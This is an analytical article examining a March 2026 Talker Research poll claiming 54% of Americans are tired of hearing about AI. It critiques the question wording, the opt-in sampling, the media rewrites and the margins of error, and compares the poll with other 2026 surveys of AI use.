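# The Talker Research survey on Americans being tired of hearing about AI

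## The survey and what it reported

In March 2026 the American polling company Talker Research asked 2,000 adults in the United States seven questions about artificial intelligence (AI). The questions covered how often they heard about AI, how they felt about it, how much they used it and whether they ever got tired of it. In April the company published a news story about the answers. The story began by reporting that a majority of Americans now use AI to some degree but that 54% are "getting tired of hearing" about it. It also reported that 46% believe AI is everywhere and nearly impossible to escape.

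Headlines soon reported the 54% figure, which may not reflect people's opinion of AI itself, though it is easy to read that way. A person can be sick of hearing about AI and still use it every morning, or distrust it deeply without finding the subject tiresome. In Talker's own results, more people felt positively about AI (40%) than negatively (30%). How much the 54% figure means depends on how the questions were worded, who answered them and what other surveys have found. The kind of company that ran the survey is also relevant.

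### A pollster that makes news stories

Talker Research ran the survey online from 5 to 8 March 2026, among "general population Americans who have access to the internet". According to the note at the foot of its story, the company both commissioned and conducted the survey, so no outside client had a product to promote, though Talker itself sells surveys.

Talker Research sells two main services, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. One is custom research, where the client decides what to ask and how many people to ask. The other is a public relations survey, where Talker's journalists help write the questions and then a news story, with "guaranteed coverage" in the media. The standard package in Talker Research's *Boost campaigns with research-led insights* is about 20 questions and 2,000 respondents. A sister business, We are Talker, gets the resulting stories into the press.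 The trade term for this is earned media, meaning coverage that journalists choose to run rather than advertising that a company pays for.

Rick Maughan, Talker's head of content, described the work as "survey-led news" in an interview for BuzzStream's *What Makes a Compelling Survey Idea?*. He judges an idea by whether colleagues forget about the brief and start telling anecdotes. He said Talker publishes some polls purely for itself, because a topic "demands a survey". The AI poll had no client and looks like one of these. Maughan also said the company is usually confident of getting something interesting from around 20 questions in a variety of formats.

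This affects which subjects Talker picks, but it does not make a result wrong. In *What makes research-led stories actually work for audiences, journalists and AI search?*, Talker Research writes that the strongest stories "evidence something that already feels inherently true with real data". Weariness with AI talk fits that description fairly well. For client work, the story can come before the questionnaire. In a template used for a different survey, Talker Research (2026) tells the client that "the questions reflect the already approved story angle and sample copy". That rule is for clients and does not prove that Talker had its AI story in mind before it wrote its AI questions. Still, polling and reporting are closely linked at the company.

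Newspapers can use Talker Research's stories for free. The terms in *Republishing our data-led stories* allow an outlet to print a story as written, copy paragraphs or single figures from it, or rewrite it in its own style, on any platform and for as long as it likes. The outlet may also sell advertising around the text. In return, Talker asks the outlet to credit it and any client who paid for the research.

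Talker Research was called OnePoll U.S. until 2024. It announced the new name on its site on 18 April 2024, and said there that it had started in New York in 2014 as the American arm of a British research agency and media business. We are Talker was previously called 72Point Inc., according to OnePoll's *Create content and drive earned media campaigns with PR surveys*. Both are now arms of Talker Inc., along with Talker News.

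### Where the 2,000 people came from

Talker finds most of its respondents through opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer online surveys. According to Talker Research's *Process + methodology*, the company also recruits people who are doing something else online and agree to answer a survey for a virtual reward, usually one connected with what they were doing. Respondents collect points worth a small sum of money. Talker removes anyone who finishes in less than a third of the median time, uses a captcha to catch bots, blocks people from answering twice and checks the written answers for nonsense.

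The main alternative is a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so that they know each person's chance of selection. In the same week, the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos used this method for *Polling on AI usage* (2026). They questioned 2,021 American adults between 3 and 5 March, using a panel that recruits its members by sampling home addresses and does not accept volunteers.

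Pollsters have two common ways to make a sample more like the country's population. Before the survey runs, they can set quotas, which are target numbers of respondents of a given kind, such as women or people over 60. Afterwards, they can weight the data by counting some respondents more and others less, so that the sample matches the population. Epoch AI and Ipsos weighted their answers to US Census figures. Talker does not weight its data and relies on quotas and similar controls.

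It is unclear whether Talker set any quotas in March. Talker says on its methodology page that it adjusts recruitment during a survey until the quotas are full. In its FAQ, however, it explains that its "nationally representative" surveys have quotas for age, gender and region, while its "general population" surveys have none. The AI survey is labeled "general population", and its questionnaire lists no quotas. How much this weakens the 54% as an estimate for Americans depends on how accurate opt-in panels are in general, which other researchers have tested.

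Talker publishes its questionnaires, which many producers of survey stories do not. It belongs to the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), whose members promise to disclose their methods. Membership is not a mark of quality, since AAPOR says in *Transparency Initiative* that it "makes no judgment about the approach, quality or rigor of the methods being disclosed".

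### The published figures

The table lists the percentages Talker published from its AI questions. It uses the news story's wording, which sometimes differs from what respondents saw.

| Subject | Answer, as Talker reported it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Being tired of AI | "Getting tired of hearing" about it | 54% |
| Hearing about AI | It is everywhere and nearly impossible to escape | 46% |
| | Social media or work mostly "pushes" it on them | 29% |
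| Feeling about AI | Positive | 40% |
| | Neutral | 30% |
| | Negative | 30% |
| Use of AI | Every day | 16% |
| | A few times a week | 21% |
| | A few times a month | 12% |
| | Rarely | 20% |
| Whether AI has met expectations (users only) | Completely | 30% |
| | Partially | 48% |
| | Not yet, but it might | 17% |
| | It never will | 6% |
| Escaping AI | Could effectively find a way to get away from it | 41% |

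The four levels of use add up to 69%, Talker's figure for people who use AI at all. The four answers on expectations add up to 101%, presumably because of rounding. They are also calculated from fewer respondents than the other figures, because people who never use AI, or didn't know whether they did, skipped that question.

While 54% said they were tired of hearing about AI, 46% did not. The share who called AI inescapable was also 46%, but this is a coincidence, as the figures come from different questions. Talker published nothing on how far the answers overlap, so it is unclear whether most of the tired respondents also felt surrounded by AI. The story also didn't break down the AI results by age, gender, region or income, although the questionnaire provides for all four splits.

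The rest of the story is anecdote and commentary. Talker asked respondents to say in their own words how they would escape from AI, and printed three replies. One person would rent a lakeside cabin in Minnesota, stock it with food and water and unplug everything. Another would "destroy my phone". The story also includes comments from the *Forbes* contributor Caroline Castrillon and the software engineer Siddhant Khare about exhaustion among people who work with AI. Neither was describing Talker's respondents, and this exhaustion is a different complaint from being tired of hearing about AI.

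### One questionnaire, several stories

Talker Research's *Snap Poll Challenge* (2026), the full questionnaire, has 28 numbered items after the opening ones on gender, age and state. Only the first seven are about AI. The rest cover, in order, household income (one item), peace of mind and what people would pay for it (six), how 2026 was going (seven), and intuition (seven).

A questionnaire like this one, which covers several unrelated subjects, is called an omnibus survey. Pollsters usually run one to split the cost among clients. Talker Research's *Fast, affordable omnibus* offers clients one to ten questions in a survey shared with other companies, and SSRS (2025), another American pollster, combines several clients' questions in the same way twice a month. Talker seems to have used the whole March questionnaire for its own newsroom, since the resulting stories name no client.

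The order of the questions counts in favour of the AI results. Respondents were asked about AI before they were asked how many days a month they feel stressed or financially anxious, and whether they are having an existential crisis. Answering those questions first might well have made them readier to say they were tired of something.

Talker published the stories over about three weeks. According to Talker Research's list of its stories, the one about AI came out on 13 April, followed by "I'm basically psychic" on 15 April, a story about 2026 being "stressful" on 29 April, and one about the price of peace of mind on 4 May.

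The psychic story shows how an answer becomes a headline. Respondents chose one of four descriptions of their intuition, the most confident of which read "I'm basically psychic – My gut is almost never wrong". A person who just thought they had good instincts had good reason to pick that option, but Talker Research reported that 19% of Americans, and 30% of Generation Z, believe they are basically psychic. The same story also reported that 43% said the rise of AI had made people less in touch with their intuition, a finding the AI story leaves out.

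For the peace-of-mind story, Talker Research calculated that respondents would pay about $57,000 a year for various kinds of security, out of an average household income of about $79,000. This is a little under three-quarters of that income, as the story's text says, but the headline called it "nearly their entire salary".

### How the story spread

The AI story began circulating around 9 April 2026. Talker Research (2026) posted its own version on 13 April under a rather mild headline, "69% of Americans use AI, but views on it are still evolving", and put the 54% second. Other outlets emphasized that people were tired of hearing about AI. Scripps News' *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI* is nearly a straight reprint, which keeps even the cabin in Minnesota and adds links to two of the broadcaster's own AI stories. Columbia Gorge News, a local paper in the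 Pacific Northwest, ran Talker's text word for word.

Some newsrooms edited the story more heavily. Lee's *AI burnout looms over more than half of Americans* (2026), for the Orlando radio station WDBO, cut it to a few short paragraphs, which the station filed under local news. Lee kept the percentages and Khare's advice but credited the numbers only to "a recent survey", without naming Talker. The word "burnout" was also the station's. Idaho Business Review's *Majority of Americans tired of hearing about AI despite widespread use* (2026), published on 14 April, rewrote the story more fully. It added figures on students turning to the trades and a Harvard Kennedy School poll in which 59% of people aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to jobs. These additions shifted the article's focus to losing work to AI, although Talker had not asked anyone whether AI threatened their job.

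All of these articles rely on the same survey of 2,000 responses, so their repetition of the 54% figure adds no evidence for it.

Part of the distribution is probably automatic. A later Talker News story, *What’s making 4 in 5 Americans doubt AI?* (2026), appeared on a local newspaper publisher's website on 22 June, in the national news section and under Talker's own byline. It got there through the TownNews Content Exchange, which news sites use to share articles.

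The psychic story spread in much the same way. Local papers, including the Manchester Times, reprinted it as *One in five Americans think they have psychic abilities*. In *Gen Z don’t really think they’re psychic*, an article for *The Skeptic*, Michael Marshall found it in the *New York Post*, a humorous column in the *Guardian* and StudyFinds, a website that reports on new research. The *Post* ran it on 16 April with the byline "Talker Staff, SWNS". SWNS is a British newswire that Marshall links to the same group of businesses as 72 Point and OnePoll. He regards the psychic poll as an advertisement for the company that ran it.

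## What people were asked and how the answers were reported

Talker put the phrase "getting tired of hearing" in quotation marks in its AI story, but the phrase appears nowhere in the questionnaire the company published. In the psychic poll, by contrast, the headline phrase came from an answer that respondents could choose. Other parts of the AI story also differ from what respondents read, and several of the changes make them sound more fed up than their answers did.

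| Share | What respondents read | What Talker reported |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | "Do you ever feel tired of hearing about AI or using AI?" (Yes) | "Getting tired of hearing" about it |
| 46% | "It's everywhere — it feels like I can never escape it." | AI is everywhere and nearly impossible to escape |
| 29% | "I mostly see it on social media or at work." | Social media or work mostly pushes it on them |
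| 48% of users | "Yes, somewhat" (it has lived up to expectations) | It has "only partially" lived up to them |
| 17% of users | "No, but maybe someday" | It might do so "in the near future" |
| 6% of users | "No, and I doubt it ever will" | It never will |

### Tired of hearing or tired of using

The question behind the 54% covered both hearing about AI and using it. Respondents could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", but Talker did not publish how the other 46% split between "No" and "Unsure". In its story, Talker Research reported only the part about hearing. The summary above the version that Talker Research (2026) posted under the milder headline states more bluntly that 54% "say they're tired of hearing about AI". A closer paraphrase would be that 54% sometimes feel tired of hearing about AI or of using it.

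This is a double-barrelled question, meaning one that asks about two things but allows only one answer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the example of asking how much confidence people had in President Obama to handle domestic and foreign policy. Someone who trusted him on only one had no good answer. Because Talker's question uses "or", a person who is sick of AI headlines but happy with the tools can truthfully answer "Yes", and so can a person who never reads about AI but is tired of correcting a chatbot's work. A "Yes" therefore doesn't show which complaint a person has, while a "No" rules out both.

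Menold (2020) concludes in *Double Barreled Questions* that people asked about two subjects in one question may consider one and disregard the other. Menold ran two randomised experiments that compared these double-barrelled questions with versions that kept only one of the subjects. The average answers differed between versions, and further tests showed that the versions did not measure the same thing on the same scale. At least one of the single-subject versions also better captured what it was supposed to measure. Yet people spent no longer on the double-barrelled questions, and sometimes answered them faster. If people considered only one subject in Talker's survey, some answered for hearing about AI and others for using it, and the 54% mixes the two.

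Talker's figures on AI use don't show how many of the 54% who said yes were tired of using AI and how many were tired of hearing about it. Since 69% of respondents use AI, all of the 54% could be users who are tired of using it but don't mind hearing about it, or all of them could be tired of hearing about it. Neither extreme is likely, but the published totals allow both and everything in between. If only 40% of respondents had used AI, at least 14% of the sample would have been non-users who said yes, presumably because they were tired of hearing about it.

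If only people who use AI at least a few times a week (37% of respondents) get tired of using it, then at least 17% of the sample must have meant that they were tired of hearing about it. That is far below 54%, and the assumption is only a guess about people's habits.

Even if all of the 31% who never use AI, or don't know whether they do, had said yes, the other 23 percentage points of the yes total would have to come from users, so at least a third of users said yes.

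Breaking down the tiredness answers by how often people use AI would help a great deal, because non-users who said yes can hardly have meant that they were tired of using it. Talker Research offers its clients breakdowns by any single-answer question, including the one about AI use. The AI story doesn't include this breakdown, but Talker invites journalists to ask for the data.

### How easy it was to say yes

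Because the question used the word "ever", someone who was annoyed once by an AI advert could answer yes, and so could someone who is weary of the subject every day. Later in the same questionnaire, Talker Research asked how many days a month people feel stressed and offered seven answers from less than one day to all 30, plus "Not sure". A similar scale for the AI question would have shown how much of the 54% was occasional irritation.

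Talker also presented only one side in this question. It did not ask whether people were tired of hearing about AI or still interested in it, although it offered both sides in other questions, such as how "positively or negatively" people feel about AI and how "effectively or ineffectively" they could escape it. In its guidance on good practice, AAPOR (2022) advises against wording that presents one side of an issue, and warns that respondents tend to say "yes" or "agree" to please an interviewer. Talker's respondents had no interviewer, and Pew Research Center finds the tendency to agree weaker when people fill in a survey by themselves, so it probably added less to the 54% than it would have in a telephone poll.

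"Getting tired" suggests a change over time, and Talker went further, describing both AI use and fatigue as "on the rise". The survey provides no evidence of a rise in either, because Talker didn't ask people whether they had become more tired of AI or had started using it more, and the story compares neither figure with an earlier one. AAPOR sums up the standard for tracking opinion as "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure", but Talker had no earlier measure to repeat. AI use may well have been rising in 2026, but the evidence for that has to come from other surveys.

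Some newsrooms made claims that went beyond the 54% finding. The Idaho Business Review wrote that many Americans had "grown weary of constantly hearing about the necessity and benefits" of AI, but Talker had not asked what kind of talk people were tired of. They may have been tired of hearing about layoffs or chatbots giving bad advice. For WDBO, Lee attributed the fatigue to AI's "constant presence" in people's lives, which combines the question about tiredness with the one about how often people hear of AI.

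### From "on social media" to "pushed"

The 46% and the 29% come from the first question, in which Talker asked people to pick the statement that "best describes how often you hear about" AI. The "it" in "It's everywhere" therefore most naturally means talk about AI. But Talker reported that 46% believe AI itself is everywhere and nearly impossible to escape, which readers could easily take to mean that the technology is turning up in phones, offices and shops. "Believe" is also stronger than what respondents said, which was only that it "feels like" they can never escape. The Idaho Business Review put "nearly impossible to escape" in quotation marks, which makes Talker's paraphrase look like the respondents' own words, and added that this was in their daily lives.

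The story changed the wording of the 29% answer more. These people chose "I mostly see it on social media or at work", which only describes where they come across AI. In the story, they "see it mostly being pushed on them by social media or by work", though no answer to this question mentions pushing. Replacing "on" and "at" with "by" also makes social media and work sound responsible.

Other outlets had no reason to doubt the new version and repeated it. The Idaho Business Review reported that 29% "felt" that AI was being "pushed" upon them. Lee left out social media and work altogether and told listeners in Orlando only that 29% felt AI was being pushed onto them, which kept nothing of the original answer except its percentage. Talker's phrase "a further 29%" also encourages readers to add the 29% to the 46% and conclude that three-quarters of Americans feel beset by AI, though only the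 46% had chosen an answer that expressed anything like that.

The remaining 25% or so chose either "I don't personally hear about it that often" or "I actively avoid hearing about AI." Talker did not report how many chose each. The figure for active avoidance would have been especially useful, because it describes a behavior and concerns only hearing about AI. If most of this group were avoiding the subject, that would support the story's theme quite strongly, but if most simply didn't hear about AI much, that would count against the idea that Americans can't get away from it.

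The four statements also overlap, although Pew Research Center recommends answers that do not. A person who hears about AI constantly, mainly at work, could pick either of the first two. Someone who avoids the subject because it is everywhere could pick the first or the last. People who hear about AI all day and enjoy it had no answer that fitted, since the only statement for hearing about it a lot also includes a complaint.

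Offering a ready-made answer can also increase how many people give it. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of answers, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when answering in their own words. Similarly, fewer than 46% of Talker's respondents might have said "I can never escape it" if the survey hadn't supplied the sentence.

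That statement was also first in the list, and people who fill in a survey by themselves are more likely to choose the answer at the top. Pollsters often shuffle the answers so that the same one doesn't always have this advantage. The questionnaire has an instruction to shuffle the answers for eight later questions, all of which let people choose several answers, but it has no such instruction for this question.

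### Expectations and escape

Talker reported the answers about feelings and use fairly accurately. It combined "very" and "somewhat" positive into one figure, and did the same for negative, so readers can't tell how strongly people felt. Its reporting of the answers about expectations needs more correction.

Only AI users saw the question "has it lived up to your expectations?" The story leaves this out, so a reader would naturally assume that the 48% refers to all Americans. Since 69% of the sample use AI, multiplying each figure by 0.69 gives the share of all respondents.

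| Has AI lived up to your expectations? | Share of users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, completely | 30% | 21% |
| Yes, somewhat | 48% | 33% |
| No, but maybe someday | 17% | 12% |
| No, and I doubt it ever will | 6% | 4% |
| Did not see the question | – | 31% |

The "nearly half" of users who found that AI had only partially delivered are about a third of the whole sample, or some 660 people. The answer they chose was "Yes, somewhat". Paraphrasing this as "only partially" isn't false, but it moves the emphasis from what AI did to what it failed to do. The two "Yes" answers together make up 78% of users, or about 54% of all respondents, which would have supported a much more positive headline. The same share of respondents said they were tired of hearing about AI or using it.

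Talker also changed what people were comparing AI with. Respondents judged AI against their own expectations, but Talker reported that it fell short of "the capabilities they were told the technology could handle". This implies a broken promise, when someone's expectations could just as well have come from trying a chatbot once. In one change that favours AI, Talker reported that the 17% who answered "maybe someday" think AI might meet their expectations in the near future, although "someday" could be decades away.

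The word "escape" also came from Talker. In the last two AI questions, it asked how effectively people could escape AI, and how they would do it, "if you were to ever feel tired of AI". Everyone got these questions, including people who had just said they never felt tired of it. In the story, some Americans "are contemplating how they could ever 'escape' the technology", but they were doing so because Talker had asked them to. The cabin in Minnesota is an answer to a hypothetical question, and the person who thought of it may be content with AI. The 41% who thought they could escape presumably includes both "very" and "somewhat" effectively. The other 59% includes people who chose the neutral middle answer, and Talker did not publish how many did.

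### The order of the questions

The survey asked about AI before it asked about stress and money, so those topics were less likely to affect the answers about AI. But respondents read "I can never escape it" four questions before Talker asked whether they were tired of AI. Someone who agreed with that sentence might have answered "Yes" to the later question to be consistent.

Such effects can be large. In December 2008, Pew Research Center asked people whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. When the question came right after one about President Bush's performance, 88% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 78% when it did not. A shift half that size would lower Talker's 54% to 49%, and the headlines could not have said "more than half of Americans." There is no way to know whether question order affected the March answers. Three questions separated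 the "escape" statement from the one about tiredness, and opinions about a president may be easier to influence than opinions about AI.

The earlier questions could also have affected the answers about tiredness. Talker asked how often people use AI, then asked users whether it had met their expectations, and then asked about tiredness. Users had therefore just been thinking about using AI when they reached a question about "hearing about AI or using AI". If they considered only one of the two, as Menold's experiments suggest people may, it could easily have been using AI, which Talker left out of its story.

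Pollsters can deal with order effects by varying the order. Consumer Reports' *March 2026 Omnibus Results* (2026) covers a survey from the same month with six blocks of questions on different topics. Respondents saw five blocks in random order and the sixth last. Consumer Reports also rotated answers and wording where it saw fit, and noted each case beside the results.

### How far the published file can be trusted

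Talker deserves credit for publishing its questions, because readers could not check the story without them. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021) requires members to release the exact wording of the questions they report on, along with anything earlier in the survey that might reasonably have influenced the answers. Talker released all 28 items, including those on unrelated subjects. Members do not have to disclose the percentage for every answer immediately, so they can meet the immediate disclosure requirements and still leave gaps like the missing 25%.

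Talker does not label the file as final, and it may not be the final version. In the questionnaire for another survey, the *Gen Z Trend Report*, Talker Research says at the front that the questions are a draft and that its researchers will still review them and add routing, meaning rules about who sees which question. The March questionnaire already has routing, so it looks further along, but it still has errors. For example, one instruction tells the software to skip a question for anyone who answered "N/A" to the previous one, but "N/A" is not an option there.

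The file very likely belongs to the survey. Talker links to a questionnaire from its AI story, and the published results fit the items in the file, including the four answers about expectations. Other stories from the same fieldwork fit too. In its psychic story, Talker Research reported that 11% don't believe in intuition, which is one of the answers in the file. For its story about a "stressful" year, Talker Research (2026) counted the "plot twists" in people's lives, a phrase from the questionnaire. Still, a single question could have been edited late. If Talker took out "or using AI" before 5 March, the 54% would be a cleaner measure of being tired of hearing about AI, and the criticism of the double-barrelled wording would no longer apply.

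### Better questions

Lenzner and Menold (2016), in *Question Wording*, divide answering a survey question into four tasks: understanding it, remembering the relevant facts, forming a judgement and fitting that judgement to the answers on offer. "Do you ever feel tired" makes remembering hard, because it covers no particular period, and "hearing about AI or using AI" makes it hard to fit two judgements into one answer. A short set of questions could avoid both problems:

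1. How positively or negatively do you feel about AI? (Talker's five answers, from very positively to very negatively.)
2. In the past seven days, how often did you see, read or hear something about AI? (Several times a day; about once a day; a few times; once; not at all; not sure.)
3. Would you like to hear more about AI than you do now, less, or about the same amount?
4. In the past seven days, on how many days, if any, did you feel tired of hearing about AI? (None; one or two; three to five; six or seven; not sure.)
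5. How often, if at all, do you use AI? (Talker's answers.)
6. For users only: in the past seven days, on how many days, if any, did you feel tired of using AI? (The same answers as for hearing, plus "I did not use AI in the past seven days".)
7. For users only: has AI turned out better than you expected, worse, or about as you expected?
8. How easy or difficult would it be for you to go a week without hearing about AI?
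9. How easy or difficult would it be for you to go a week without using AI?

The general question about feelings comes first because AAPOR recommends putting general questions before specific ones on the same subject. Half the respondents, chosen at random, could answer the question about using AI before the one about hearing about it, which would show whether the order affected the answers.

A new survey could also usefully run a split-ballot experiment, giving a random half of the sample Talker's original tiredness question and the other half a version without "or using AI". If 54% said yes to the original and 50% to the shorter version, the double-barrelled wording would have made little difference. If only 35% said yes to the shorter version, it would show that most Americans are not tired of hearing about AI.

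## Whether the sample can speak for Americans

Even with better questions, the 54% would be a good estimate for the country only if the people who answered were like other Americans. Talker's description of its method gives some reason to doubt that they were, and other researchers have measured how large the errors in surveys of this kind tend to be.

### How people get into the sample

Talker's respondents are volunteers. Talker Research recruits panel members, who must confirm an email address before joining, through social media campaigns, affiliate networks and deals with websites. It also finds respondents while they are doing something else online. Both methods favour people who spend a lot of time online and don't mind answering questions for small sums. It is hard to guess whether that makes them more or less tired of AI, because they probably see more AI adverts than most people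 but may also like technology more.

People without internet access can't take part, as Talker acknowledges on its methodology page. This probably has little effect on the 54% figure. If 5% of adults were offline and none of them were tired of AI, the figure for all adults would still be about 51%.

Talker doesn't weight its data. According to its methodology page, it uses quotas instead, but it published none for this survey. Without a quota for age, for example, the sample could have had too few people over 60, and no weighting would have corrected this. YouGov, a polling company that also uses an opt-in panel, weights its samples heavily. For *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult citizens from 1 to 5 April, YouGov weighted the answers by age, race, education, past votes and several other characteristics. Some respondents counted as six people and others as about a twentieth of one.

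Even then, a sample can match the census on age and education and still have too many people who enjoy filling in surveys. An AAPOR task force examined this problem in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010) and advised researchers to avoid volunteer panels when they want accurate estimates for a whole population. The task force pointed out that a panel of 3 million people included only about 2% of America's adult internet users, and that in many cases 10% or fewer of its members responded to a survey. It accepted that volunteer panels are good enough for some other purposes. Not every member agreed with the conclusions, and Doug Rivers of Stanford University asked for his name to be removed from the report.

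### The margin of error

For a random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. Talker's figure of 54% from 2,000 people would then have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/2,000), or 2.2 percentage points. The range would be 51.8% to 56.2%, entirely above half. If pollsters drew many random samples and calculated a range this way for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure.

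The formula only works if the participants are a random sample. Such a sample differs from the population by chance, and the difference tends to shrink as the sample grows. A larger sample doesn't correct for the ways volunteers differ from other people. If people who join panels are five points more likely than other Americans to be tired of AI, a survey of 2,000 or 2 million of them will come out about five points too high.

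To its credit, Talker gave no margin of error in its AI story. AAPOR tells members to publish one for a volunteer sample only if they explain the statistical model behind it. Otherwise, they should state that they are not giving one and what this means for the conclusions. Talker's methodology page states that the sample is not a probability sample, but it has no such statement about precision. It also says Talker calculates statistical significance at the 95% level, a calculation that, like a margin of error, normally relies on random sampling.

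YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for its April survey. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of 3.0 points. The other 0.9 points come from weighting some respondents much more heavily than others.

### How far off opt-in polls tend to be

A better guide is how far opt-in surveys have been off when researchers could check the answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared answers from nearly 30,000 American adults, surveyed in the summer of 2021, with official figures on 28 subjects, including smoking and voting. Half the adults came from three opt-in samples and half from three panels that recruit by drawing home addresses at random. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the random panels by 2.6.

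If Talker's result is off by up to 5.8 points in either direction, the true figure is between 48% and 60%. The true figure could also fall outside that range, since 5.8 points is an average error, not a maximum. Talker's error may well be larger than average, because all three opt-in samples in Pew's test had quotas for age, gender, race and education, and Pew also weighted them. But Pew tested facts about people's lives, and no official records show who is tired of AI, so errors on Talker's question could be larger or smaller.

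Opt-in samples did beat the random panels on one subject, voter turnout. Two of the three came within a point of the actual turnout in the 2020 presidential election, while the random panels overestimated it by eight or nine points because politically active people are more willing to join such panels.

The errors were much larger for young and Hispanic adults. On the 25 subjects with official figures for smaller groups, the opt-in samples missed by 11.2 points for people aged 18 to 29 and 10.8 points for Hispanic adults, compared with 6.4 points for all adults. Talker's AI story doesn't break down its results by age or ethnicity, so it at least doesn't report the least reliable numbers.

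### People who say yes to everything

Pew blames much of the error on "bogus respondents", who make little or no effort to answer truthfully. On average, 8% of the people in its opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 12% of adults under 30 in a February 2022 opt-in survey said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero.

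Talker's question about being tired of AI had "Yes" as an answer, so anyone who ticks yes to everything counts as tired. If 10% of respondents do this, they account for 10 of the 54 yes answers in every 100. Without them, 44 of the remaining 90 people said yes, which is 49%, just short of a majority.

| Respondents who always tick yes | Share of the others who said yes |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| 4% | 52% |
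| 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 49% |

The majority disappears at exactly 8%, which coincidentally is also Pew's average. Pew's 8% measures something slightly different, since a person can say yes to ten questions out of sixteen without saying yes to all of them. Careless people who tick answers at random would have the opposite effect, because Talker's question had three answers and only about a third of these people would tick yes. If they made up 10% of the sample, the share of yes answers among everyone else would be 56%.

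False answers distort findings about rare opinions the most. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question a month later, 3% agreed. If 10% of respondents always tick yes, a true figure of 3% rises to 13%, and a true figure of 49% rises to 54%. Such respondents could therefore explain why Talker found a majority, but not why it found that a great many people are tired of AI.

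In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews and judged that 4% to 7% of those from opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% on panels that recruit by address. They counted as bogus anyone who took the survey twice, reported living abroad, repeatedly gave written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. These respondents favored positive answers, with 78% approving of President Trump's performance and 84% approving of Obamacare. Removing them from the three opt-in panels lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two points.

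A correction of that size would lower Talker's figure to 52%. It might also lower the 40% who feel positively about AI, because people who approve of everything presumably approve of AI.

Talker removes some bogus respondents before it counts the answers. Its speed check probably doesn't catch many, since 87% of the bogus respondents in the study by Kennedy and colleagues passed one. A question designed to catch inattentive people did little better, with 84% passing. Talker's checks on written answers and repeat respondents look more useful, since they deal with two of the four behaviours on the researchers' list. But Talker doesn't say in its story how many people it removed from the AI survey.

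Large pollsters have trouble with this too. In 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which used YouGov's opt-in surveys to report that monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 had risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* cites a long-running survey that uses random samples, in which 8% of people aged 18 to 34 were Christian churchgoers in 2018 and 6% were in 2024.

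The Bible Society retracted the report on 26 March 2026, after Talker ran its survey but before it published its AI story. YouGov admitted in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that fraudulent respondents had made "a few points difference to the key result", partly because it had not used its anti-fraud measures properly. Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) quotes Chris Curtis, a market researcher who has worked for YouGov, as writing that many other firms would not have bothered with such measures at all.

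An error of a few percentage points matters less for Talker's broad finding than for a claim about a small group of young churchgoers, but it could make "more than half" wrong. "About half" would be a safer description of what Talker found.

### Answers from AI programs

A newer worry is that some respondents are AI programs. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI program could give believable answers to online surveys and get past nearly all the usual checks. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), just 10 to 52 fake responses would have flipped the predicted result in seven major national polls before the 2024 election.

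Those polls were very close, and Talker's result would be harder to fake. To turn an even split into 54% in a sample of 2,000, about 160 of the respondents would have to be fakes that answered yes. It is hard to see why anyone would do that to a poll about being tired of AI. People are more likely to fake responses to collect the reward for completing surveys, and they would have no reason to make their programs favour either answer.

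Westwood showed what is possible, but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a single survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that monitors its members over time. They have an interest in the matter because one of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

Estimates of how common AI respondents are vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that Prolific paid for, in which researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI. They flagged 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thinks careless humans are the bigger problem.

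*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one test for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. The failure rate was below 20% on six of the seven. Some who failed may have been humans who looked up answers or pasted in text.

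Talker's methodology page doesn't name the panels it uses, so outsiders can't tell which of these rates is closest to its own.

### Comparing the figures on AI use

Comparing Talker's figures for AI use with those from other polls taken around the same time gives a rough check on its sample. YouGov (2026) asked about AI use in a mid-February poll for *The Economist* and again in its April survey. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 adults from Pew's random panel.

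| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Subject of the question | Use it at all | Use it daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talker Research | 5–8 March | AI | 69% | 16% |
| YouGov | 13–16 February | AI | 63% (have used it) | Not given (23% use it "regularly") |
| YouGov | 1–5 April | AI tools | 63% | 21% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | Chatbots | About half | About a quarter |

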